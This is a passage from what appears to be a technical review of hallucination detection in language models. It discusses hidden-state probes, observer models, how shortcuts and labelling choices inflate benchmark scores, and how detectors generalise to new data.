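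A small neural network can replace the logistic regression. It can detect patterns that a linear probe misses, but its success is weaker evidence about the language model, because the network itself may compute part of the result. *PARALLAX* (2026), a controlled comparison of detection methods, includes both types of probe.

### SAPLMA and the first evidence

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early probe called SAPLMA. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing 1 with 34, a number from another row. They ran each statement through a 32-layer language model and trained a separate probe on each of five layers, from the 16th to the last. Each probe was a small network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained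 the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, so patterns specific to one topic couldn't help.

A network trained to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7B at the best layer. About half the statements were true, so chance accuracy was about 50%. The same network reached only 54% on vectors from BERT, an older and smaller encoder, so the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. OPT-6.7b also scored only 54% when prompted for a verdict with a few labelled examples, so its hidden states contained information about truth that its written verdicts lacked.

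A probe on Llama 2's hidden states was 92% accurate on statements about cities but 69% accurate on those about chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the model's training text contained more about cities, which would fit the idea that the probe depends on the model's stored knowledge. Unfamiliar wording also lowered the score. "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player, got a truth score of 0.05, although Azaria and Mitchell count it as true.

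SAPLMA did worse on errors that a generator had made. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, its accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% depending on the layer, and it classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Tuning the threshold on some of the sentences raised accuracy at the best layer to 71%. A generator selects likely text, so its errors are usually plausible, which is seldom true of an atomic number taken from the wrong row of a table.

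### A detector of hallucinated entities

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on generators' own errors. The probes score each token as the generator produces it and target invented entities, such as names, dates and citations.

To create the labels, the researchers had five models write long answers about scientific topics, famous people, publications and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two labels both counted as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be mislabelled. A human annotator agreed with the labels for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught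 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The basic probe, which Obeso and colleagues call a linear value head, is the logistic regression above. They apply it to every token at a layer 95% of the way through the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). They also trained versions with LoRA adapters, which are weights added to the preceding layers, so that training could change the hidden states as well as the probe.

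Labels for whole entities create a problem, because often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final digits. The loss therefore combines a term for tokens with a term for spans:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i∈s} p_i)

BCE is the cross-entropy for two classes, y is the label, and p_i is the probe's probability for token i. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight w_i of 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers entities and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. If a hallucinated entity has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their cross-entropies add up to 6.32 before weighting in the first sum, but the entity contributes only 0.11 to the second, which uses only the score of 0.9. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token's label and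 later concentrates on the most informative tokens.

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, a resampling method, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The last column shows the share of hallucinated items that the probe with adapters caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the non-hallucinated items.

| Test set | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Probe with adapters, AUROC | Recall at 10% false alarms |
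|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data contained no mathematical solutions, and an error in reasoning needn't involve an invented entity. The probe may therefore respond to something broader, such as signs that the generator is uncertain. The MATH result is less clear than the others, though, because Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions therefore tend to get higher scores, and they may also be wrong more often. On solutions by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe was no better than semantic entropy (0.85 for both).

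An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. If 5% of the entities in ordinary use were hallucinated, and a probe had 72% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, only about a quarter of the entities it flagged would be hallucinated. The researchers also used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it raised accuracy on the questions it answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

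Adapters can change what the generator writes, but penalizing departures from the original model's predictions largely prevented this. With a suitable penalty, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUROC of 0.89, and the adapted model's answers won 53% of comparisons with the original's, as judged by GPT-4.1.

Others have replaced the linear head with a small neural network. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained both types of head using Qwen2.5-7B and entity labels like those of Obeso and colleagues. They report an AUROC on LongFact of 0.90 for the linear head and 0.95 for the network. The network's advantage is uncertain, however, because recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%, and the reported accuracy figures match the AUROC figures to four decimals, which suggests that one set is a copying error.

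### Outside knowledge enters only through the labels

Obeso and colleagues' system uses web search only during training, to determine whether each entity in the training data is real. The probe learns which hidden states tend to accompany unsupported entities, and after training its only input is the hidden state.

The linear version is too small to store the results of the searches. On Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the training set has about 25,000 answers, each of which may contain many entities. It has to learn patterns that many entities share. If a generator has no information about Marta Oleander and writes that she was born in Graz, the hidden state may resemble those of earlier inventions. The probe can then flag the claim, but it has no way of finding out that she was born in Linz. (Adapters add many more parameters, so those versions could memorise some facts.)

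A probe of this kind will probably fail to flag outdated answers. A generator that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is recalling something it learned, and its hidden states may look much as they did when the answer was correct.

### Errors that resemble recall

Some false statements also come from associations the generator has learned. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in language models' training text. A model could therefore write correctly that he worked in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether probes can distinguish such errors from correct answers.

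The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, based on facts in the Wikidata database. The model completed 3,506 of them correctly. For each of the 8,787 wrong answers, they ran the model again but blocked attention from the subject's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it directly. They measured how far the model's predictions shifted using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

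A large shift means the answer depended on what the model associates with that person. Cheang and colleagues called an error an associated hallucination if its shift exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. They found 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

They trained a separate detector of each kind for each group on 1,000 hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers, and tested it on 200 of each. The table reports AUROC scores. Its first three signals come from inside the model and are fed to a probe.

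| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals detected unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly, and results on Mistral-7B were similar. Resampling had the same weakness, with AUROCs of 0.62 for associated and 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations on LLaMA-3-8B. Training the model to decline didn't solve the problem either. After training on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new prompts of that type, compared with 82% for unassociated hallucinations after training on those.

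Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and carry little information about whether the result is true. Some of the contrast comes from the grouping method, which defines unassociated hallucinations by their weak dependence on the subject, so a probe that measures this dependence will detect them more easily. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but found the same contrast when they disturbed the hidden states directly. The grouping threshold is also arbitrary, since many correct answers must fall below their own average.

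The probes may still detect some information about truth, since the best AUROC for associated hallucinations, 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), is well above chance. That probe used the final layer, which had the lowest or nearly the lowest accuracy of the layers Azaria and Mitchell tried on their table-based statements. An earlier layer might do better, as might a larger training set. The experiment also covers only four types of fact and two fairly small models.

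### How one AUROC can hide the weak group

Most evaluations combine all hallucinations into one score. To see the effect, suppose a single detector has an AUROC of 0.60 on associated hallucinations and 0.90 on unassociated ones, measured against the same correct answers. Because AUROC averages over pairs, each group counts in proportion to its size. Associated hallucinations make up 1,406 of the 8,787 errors, or 16%, and the pooled AUROC is

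0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.85

A reader who saw only this number would think the detector was fairly good, although it would be little better than chance on one error in six. If its AUROC on associated hallucinations fell to 0.50, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.84.

Poor detection of associated hallucinations matters more for well-known subjects. Among the people with the most visited Wikipedia pages, 14% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated. With the same illustrative AUROCs, the pooled AUROC for these people would be 0.81. Among the people with the least visited pages, the shares were 1% and 94%, so the pooled AUROC would be almost 0.90. A test set full of obscure names can therefore make a detector look better than it would be on the subjects people usually ask about.

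Obeso and colleagues don't separate the two groups, so their probes could have a similar weakness despite an AUROC of 0.90. They prompt generators for as many specific details as possible, which probably leads the generators to invent many details they never learned.

### Training generators with probes

A signal of what a model has learned can be useful even if it doesn't always match the truth. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests whether such a signal can help select training data. The researchers had language models write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, then split these texts into individual claims. They removed some claims, merged the rest back into text and trained the same models on it.

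One filter kept the claims that MiniCheck classified as supported by a Wikipedia text on the subject. The other was a logistic probe on a middle layer, trained on MiniCheck's labels for claims about other subjects, which filtered claims without a reference document. Each version of the training data had the same number of claims per text. The table shows the percentage of claims in new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

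| Training text | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own, random claims kept | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own, MiniCheck filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own, probe filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The probe filter gave the best results for all three models, although the claims it kept were less accurate than those MiniCheck kept. It also came first on plots and medical terms, but its lead was only 0.1 points for Llama 2 on plots. The researchers suggest that training on accurate but unfamiliar text leads a model to make claims about subjects it has little information on. The probe tended to keep shorter, less detailed claims, and its improvement over MiniCheck was generally largest for rare subjects. Familiarity may be a more useful criterion than truth for filtering training text, so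 the result is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' findings.

Much of the improvement in the table came from writing less. Before training, Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims, and it declined 1% of requests. With the probe filter, it wrote about 10 claims and declined 29%. Keeping random claims also shortened its biographies and accounts for about half of its gain in accuracy. MiniCheck supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so the probe may have learned some of MiniCheck's mistakes. The probe failed completely on the Wikipedia biographies for Llama 2, rejecting every claim.

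In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims written by Gemma-3-12B, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's hidden states. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores were the rewards used to train Gemma. Scoring a withdrawal or correction with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini.

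The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from Gemma making fewer errors and 13 from withdrawals and corrections that resolved errors. The other 35 came from inserting the withdrawals and corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made later errors less likely. Most of the reduction therefore depended on running the probes during use.

### Reading an answer with a second model

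Outsiders can't probe closed models such as GPT-4 because the companies behind them don't release the hidden states. Several groups instead have an open model read the finished answer and apply a classifier to the open model's internal states. SAPLMA had already done something similar, since its statements from tables were not written by the model it probed.

Rathmayr and colleagues fed the source, question and answer from each RAGTruth example to a second model, which they call the observer. They averaged its hidden states over the answer's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the larger LettuceDetect model. Combining LettuceDetect's score with that of the best probe raised AUROC to 0.92. When the researchers asked the same observers directly whether an answer contained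 unsupported content, AUROC was 0.42 to 0.73. They tried just one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Pooling answers from different generators also inflates these figures. Only 9% of GPT-4's test answers contain a hallucination, compared with 56% of Mistral-7B's, so a detector can raise its AUROC by giving higher hallucination scores to anything that reads like Mistral's writing. The best probe's AUROC was 0.89 on all the answers together, but averaged 0.86 when each generator was scored separately.

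Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested seven observer models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. Their classifier uses measurements such as how much each part of the network attends to the source. Each observer's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.81 and 0.84. These scores are similar partly because some inputs are the same for every observer, including the score from Vectara's HHEM and the word overlap between source and answer. The shared inputs can't explain all of the similarity, however, because attention measurements made up over 88% of the feature importance in one part of the classifier.

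*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used an even smaller observer, Qwen3-0.6B, to check GPT-4.1-mini's answers about company accounts. It measured how closely each sentence matched the parts of the source that received most attention, and how strongly the layers thought to store facts changed Qwen's predictions. A classifier trained on these measurements had an F1 of 75%, compared with 77% for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen when each was prompted. The classifier caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but 37% of its flags were wrong. Most of the labels came from another detector, LettuceDetect, with agreement from at least one language model, so the score partly measures agreement with that detector.

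In these three studies, the observer receives a source document, takes the facts mainly from it, and compares them with the answer. This would explain why size made so little difference on RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues attribute the larger models' better results on MedHallu, a medical dataset, to medical knowledge. But the smallest observer, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had an AUROC of 0.974 there, higher than Pythia-1.4B (0.952) and Gemma-2-2B (0.965), so differences between model families may matter as much.

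An observer's hidden states also can't show what knowledge the generator had stored. Tan and colleagues' measure of stored knowledge describes Qwen, not GPT-4.1-mini. If GPT-4.1-mini adds a detail that Qwen never learned, Qwen's states don't directly indicate whether GPT-4.1-mini recalled it or made it up.

Without a source, the observer's own knowledge matters more. Obeso and colleagues used probes on five models to score one another's answers with no evidence text. Probes on larger models did better on every generator's answers, and all the probes did worse on answers from larger generators. They suggest that a small model can't recognise correct facts that only a larger one has stored, but the larger models also had more adapter weights, which could have contributed to their probes' better scores. A probe on an observer that has learned that Oleander was born in Linz might detect that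 "Graz" is wrong even if the generator's own states resembled recall. If neither model has learned her birthplace, the probe can at most detect that she is unfamiliar.

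## Audits of the benchmarks on which detectors are scored

If the wrong answers in a benchmark are worded differently from the right ones, a detector can score well without any knowledge of the subject matter. Researchers check for this problem by deleting the part of the input that should determine the label and measuring how much accuracy remains.

### Classifiers without the evidence

The method comes from natural language inference (NLI), where researchers call the text being judged the hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets. On six of the ten, it did better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a set of about 550,000 pairs, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for the most common label and 89% for the best system that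 used both texts. SNLI's hypotheses came from paid workers, who read an image caption and wrote a sentence for each label. People asked to write contradictions tend to reuse the same few words, so a classifier can use those words to predict the label.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues found the same weakness in FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the encoder BERT on the claims without the evidence, and it classified 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The leading system that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted".

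A high claim-only score doesn't prove that a classifier uses shortcuts, because it may have learned the facts during pretraining, as BERT could have from Wikipedia. To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of classifier twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors, which hold no outside knowledge. The first scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing came from the training claims. BERT scored higher than both, which could reflect stored facts or better processing of the wording.

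Parametric knowledge probably matters more in current models. Usmanova and colleagues' prompted model judged 81% of its AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence, and it had no training labels from that dataset to learn shortcuts from.

Schuster and colleagues also built a test on which the claim alone is useless. One original item pairs the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with a biography that agrees. They wrote a second claim and a second biography in which he is American, then paired each claim with each biography. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a claim-only classifier can't beat 50%. A BERT classifier trained with evidence scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims and 58.3% on the new test. Much of the new evidence is false, so a detector could fail by relying on memorized facts, such as Roth's nationality, as well as by relying on the claim's wording.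 The test measures how closely a detector follows its evidence but can't distinguish between these causes of failure.

Giving more weight to training claims that broke the pattern, such as true claims with "did not", raised BERT's score on the new test to 61.6% and lowered its score on the ordinary test, where the shortcut had helped, to 84.6%. Researchers still train hypothesis-only classifiers when trying to remove such shortcuts, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

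The claim-only score should be compared with the score on the full input. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER claims alone and 88.9% with evidence, so the evidence helped a lot. On two other fact-checking datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, RoBERTa did better without the accompanying text, which wasn't really evidence for or against the claim.

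### A word-overlap baseline

In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu ran a similar audit on hallucination detectors, most of which use a model's hidden states or token probabilities. The study covers 22 methods, 12 models and six datasets. They tested all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, but used only a few methods and two datasets for the other 11 models.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control baseline measures the word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, with extra weight on rare words. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They attribute these scores to prompts that contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. Their probe, DRIFT, which uses the changes in hidden states between layers, scored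 0.96 on HaluEval with such prompts. When the model wrote its own answers to the questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

The baseline needs the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. Its score of 0.98 therefore shows that this prompt format leaks the label, but not that every good result on HaluEval is spurious. SAPLMA, an early probe by Azaria and Mitchell, scored only 0.54 in the same format. Chundru and Biswas found more direct evidence of a shortcut for detectors that read a single answer, because their HaluEval detector kept an F1 of 0.82 after they removed the source.

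### What HaluBench contains

The best results in *PARALLAX* that passed its checks came from HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as a fair test because, they say, a model generated the answers freely and an automated judge labelled them afterwards.

According to *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HaluBench, about 10,000 of the benchmark's roughly 15,000 items come from HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on instruction. Another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets. Half of these keep the correct answer, and for the other half GPT-4o was asked to change the correct answer "subtly" so that it would be wrong. Only the 900 items from RAGTruth, or 6%, are answers that language models wrote in ordinary use.

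A probe could therefore do well on HaluBench by recognising text that a model had altered on request. Two other results in *PARALLAX* fit this explanation. The word-overlap baseline has an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, although a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench but 0.51 on RAGTruth. Since two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, the probe may have been trained on some of the same questions. The supervised probes still beat the baseline by 0.14, so they detected something beyond word overlap, but what they detected may have little to do with the errors that generators make unprompted.

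Accuracy on HaluBench can also mislead. Only 160 of its 900 RAGTruth answers contain a hallucination, so a detector that accepted every answer would be 82.2% accurate. Lynx, the 70-billion-parameter detector that Ravi and colleagues trained, scored 80.2% on them. Its overall accuracy was 87.4%, just ahead of GPT-4o's 86.5%, partly because its training set included answers from three of the four question-answering datasets, altered by GPT-4o in the same way as the benchmark's. On the fourth dataset, about company finances, GPT-4o led by 85.3% to 81.4%.

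### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains real errors marked by people. Most of the methods tested on it in *PARALLAX* scored close to chance, including SAPLMA at 0.46 and DRIFT at 0.47. According to the paper's introduction, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the results include two exceptions, a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten samples (0.78) and PRISM (0.39).

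Other researchers have reported much higher scores. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78. MIND, another detector based on hidden states, scored between 0.63 and 0.84, compared with 0.51 in *PARALLAX*. Rathmayr and colleagues, whose probes read answers written by other models, reached 0.88 to 0.89.

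The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 for training and 100 for testing, while Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 for training. On a test of 100 answers, a detector that guessed could easily score anything from 0.38 to 0.62. DRIFT also had to learn from 49,164 numbers per answer with only 400 training examples. Small training sets did no such harm on HaluBench, where the scores in *PARALLAX* had already levelled off at 20 examples, which is another sign that HaluBench's errors are easy to recognise.

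The higher scores may be somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers and used GPT-4o-mini to label them, so a probe could score higher by learning how GPT-4o-mini tends to label answers. None of the more than 500 AUROC figures in their main results is below 0.5, although many are close to it. A detector that guesses should score below 0.5 about half the time, so they may have reversed the direction of some scores after seeing the results. This would inflate the figures for the weakest detectors but hardly affect one at 0.78. Rathmayr and colleagues' figure fell to 0.86 when they scored each generator separately, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* attributes strong results on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation. Even so, the near-chance scores are better evidence that the detectors had too little training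 data than that the hidden states contain no signal.

### Errors written on request and errors made in ordinary use

*HaluEval* (2023) had ChatGPT write several wrong answers to each question and kept the hardest to detect. The paper acknowledges that the quality of these answers depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared such errors with naturally occurring ones in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector on HaluEval, on RAGTruth's question-answering portion and on TRIVIA+, their own new dataset, and tested it on held-out answers from each. The table gives F1 in per cent, with two untrained methods for comparison.

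| Detector | HaluEval (written on request) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 99.6 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 82.5 | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 34.6 | 67.5 |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on errors written on request, but its F1 was about a third lower on natural ones. The training and test answers came from the same dataset each time, so a change of subject can't explain the drop. On TRIVIA+, fine-tuning gave no advantage over prompting. The detector's 17-point lead over the prompted model on HaluEval therefore seems to come from learning how ChatGPT writes wrong answers.

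Some of the drop comes from lower base rates. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+. The precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report imply a rate of about 18% in their RAGTruth test. If half the answers in every set had been hallucinated and the detector had kept its hit and false-alarm rates, its F1 would have been about 78% on RAGTruth and 75% on TRIVIA+, still more than 20 points below its HaluEval score.

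Longer sources account for some of the fine-tuned detector's lower score on TRIVIA+ than on HaluEval. HaluEval's passages average 344 characters and TRIVIA+'s average 9,300. On TRIVIA+, the detector's F1 was 72.5% for sources under 1,000 characters and 50.4% for those over 5,000. Even with short sources, it scored far below its HaluEval result. HaluEval also has about six times as many examples as TRIVIA+, and its labels may be cleaner. Individual TRIVIA+ annotators were only about 77% accurate, so Chen and colleagues combined up to six votes on each sentence.

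To find enough errors to annotate, the dataset's questions were chosen from those on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This selection could have made the dataset unusually easy or hard, but the detectors' AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap.

### Labels that follow a different definition

In many detection papers, researchers generate new answers to quiz-style questions and label them automatically by comparing each with a short reference answer. In October 2026, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues checked such labels in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three small open models each answer 300 questions from three datasets. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where necessary, and a second labelled 300 of them. The two agreed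 well, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The researchers then compared two criteria for automatic labels. Under the support criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the truth criterion, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false claim. A true but unsupported detail, like the "2016" in the mayoral summary, counts as a hallucination only under the support criterion.

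The table adds up the errors over all three generators. The person labeled 499 answers correct and 401 hallucinated. The NLI model tests whether the reference entails the answer, and ROUGE-L measures their word overlap, with a threshold tuned on separate answers.

| Source of labels | Correct answers labelled hallucinated | Hallucinated answers labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support criterion | 381 | 4 |
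| GPT-5.4, truth criterion | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support criterion | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, truth criterion | 54 | 58 |
| NLI model | 468 | 6 |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 |

GPT-5.4 applied the support criterion literally and rejected three quarters of the correct answers. Opus 4.7, given the same prompt, seems to have applied the criterion more loosely. Rewording the prompt without changing the criterion made no detectable difference in a separate test with GPT-5-mini. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the additional details from answers, the false-alarm rate under the support criterion fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

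These errors limit the score a detector can get. A detector that was right about all 900 answers would have an accuracy of 88% against Opus 4.7's labels under the truth criterion, 71% against ROUGE-L's and 57% against GPT-5.4's under the support criterion. A worse detector could score higher by imitating the labeller, for instance by treating long answers as suspect. The support criterion is appropriate when the generator had a source document to follow, but it is misleading when researchers apply it to a three-word reference answer and report the result as factuality.

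Labels from a language model especially raise the scores of detectors that resemble it. Chen and colleagues tested a Claude detector, prompted with three worked examples, on TRIVIA+. Its F1 was 69% against human labels and 93% against a commercial model's labels, although its verdicts were the same. The F1 of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B rose only from 66% to 71%. The gap between the two detectors was therefore 3 percentage points with the human labels and 22 with the model's.

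### The same verdicts under different metrics

Belikova and Rykov, whose October 2026 review treats a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together, write it as

S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

Here d is the detector, B the benchmark, ℓ the annotated label and ℓ̂ the detector's output converted to the benchmark's format. The metric μ compares ℓ̂ with ℓ, and E averages over the benchmark's items. The same detector's scores can therefore differ with the items, the labelling rules, the conversion or the metric. The items made a large difference in Li and colleagues' results, where SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.57 to 0.67 on news summaries and 0.86 to 0.93 on requests to software tools, with the same models and procedure.

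The choice of metric matters most for detectors that mark spans. In the answer about quartiles, annotators marked "highest 75%". If a detector marks only "highest", an exact-match metric gives it 0 because the boundaries differ. Character F1 gives it 0.78 because it marked 7 of the 11 annotated characters and nothing else. Span Coverage F1, proposed by Belikova and Rykov, gives it 1 because a prediction that lies inside an annotated span gets full credit.

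They tested the metrics on the English part of the SemEval-2025 span-marking data, where several people annotated each of 154 outputs. They treated one annotator's spans as a prediction and scored them against either the text that most of the other annotators had marked or all the text that any of them had marked.

| Metric | Text marked by most | Text marked by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
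| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Even a careful human reader scores below 0.3 on exact match, so a detector with a low exact-match score may be marking errors about as well as people do. The proposed metric would give a perfect 1 to a detector that marked a single character inside every annotated span, even though those marks would cover only about 3% of the text, so its inventors recommend reporting an overlap measure alongside it.

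### Checks for a credible evaluation

Training the same detector on claims alone takes little extra work, and evaluators should report its score next to the main result. If the two scores are close, they need pairs of claims that differ only in the fact, such as "born in Linz" and "born in Graz", to test whether the detector relies on factual information or on phrasing. If the detector reads evidence, they can also replace the passage with one that reverses the correct label and count how many verdicts change.

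A benchmark should test detectors on errors that generators made without being asked to, with labels that people have checked. Chen and colleagues include these in a list of seven desirable properties, along with long sources and several generators and subjects. They find that none of 23 earlier benchmarks has all seven. Their own dataset has all of them, so the list suits it. RAGTruth lacks only a set of deliberately imperfect training labels, and a benchmark can be sound without that.

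When automatic labels are unavoidable, Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating whether the labels measure support or truth and checking a sample of them against human labels that use the same criterion. The automatic labels shouldn't come from a model closely related to any detector being tested.

All answers to one question, and all questions about one document, should go together in either the training set or the test set. Benchmarks that combine other datasets make this harder, since a detector trained on HaluEval may be tested on the same questions in HaluBench. Evaluators should also score each generator's answers separately, as Rathmayr and colleagues did.

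Evaluators should report every score with the base rate, a margin of error, and the result of giving the same verdict every time. With 100 test answers, a difference of 0.1 in AUROC can easily be due to chance. Evaluators should also choose thresholds on data separate from the test answers. When Valjakka and colleagues tuned ROUGE-L's threshold on the answers they were scoring, its kappa for Llama-3-8B's answers was 0.40, compared with 0.35 when they tuned it on other answers. A detector with more settings to adjust could gain more from being tuned on the test answers.

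## Tests on new domains, new generators and production data

Developers nearly always use a detector on data that differs from its training set. The subject can change, as when a detector trained on trivia judges medical answers. The task can change from judging answers to judging summaries, and the generator changes when a company replaces the language model behind its product. The base rate of hallucinations tends to change along with any of these. Most tests change several at once, so a lower score rarely has one obvious cause.

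Two checks help narrow down why a detector does worse on new data. A drop in AUROC can't be caused by a misplaced threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on one. If the same kind of detector does well after retraining on the new data, its input probably already held enough information, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause.

### A shortcut in RAGTruth

RAGTruth's answers come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, a team at Samsung tested ReDeEP, then the leading detector of its kind on this dataset. ReDeEP compares how much a generator attends to the source with how much its layers add from stored knowledge. On LLaMA-2-7B's answers, its AUROC was 0.73 for all tasks combined, but within individual tasks it was 0.64 on questions,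 0.58 on summaries and a worse-than-chance 0.40 on business descriptions.

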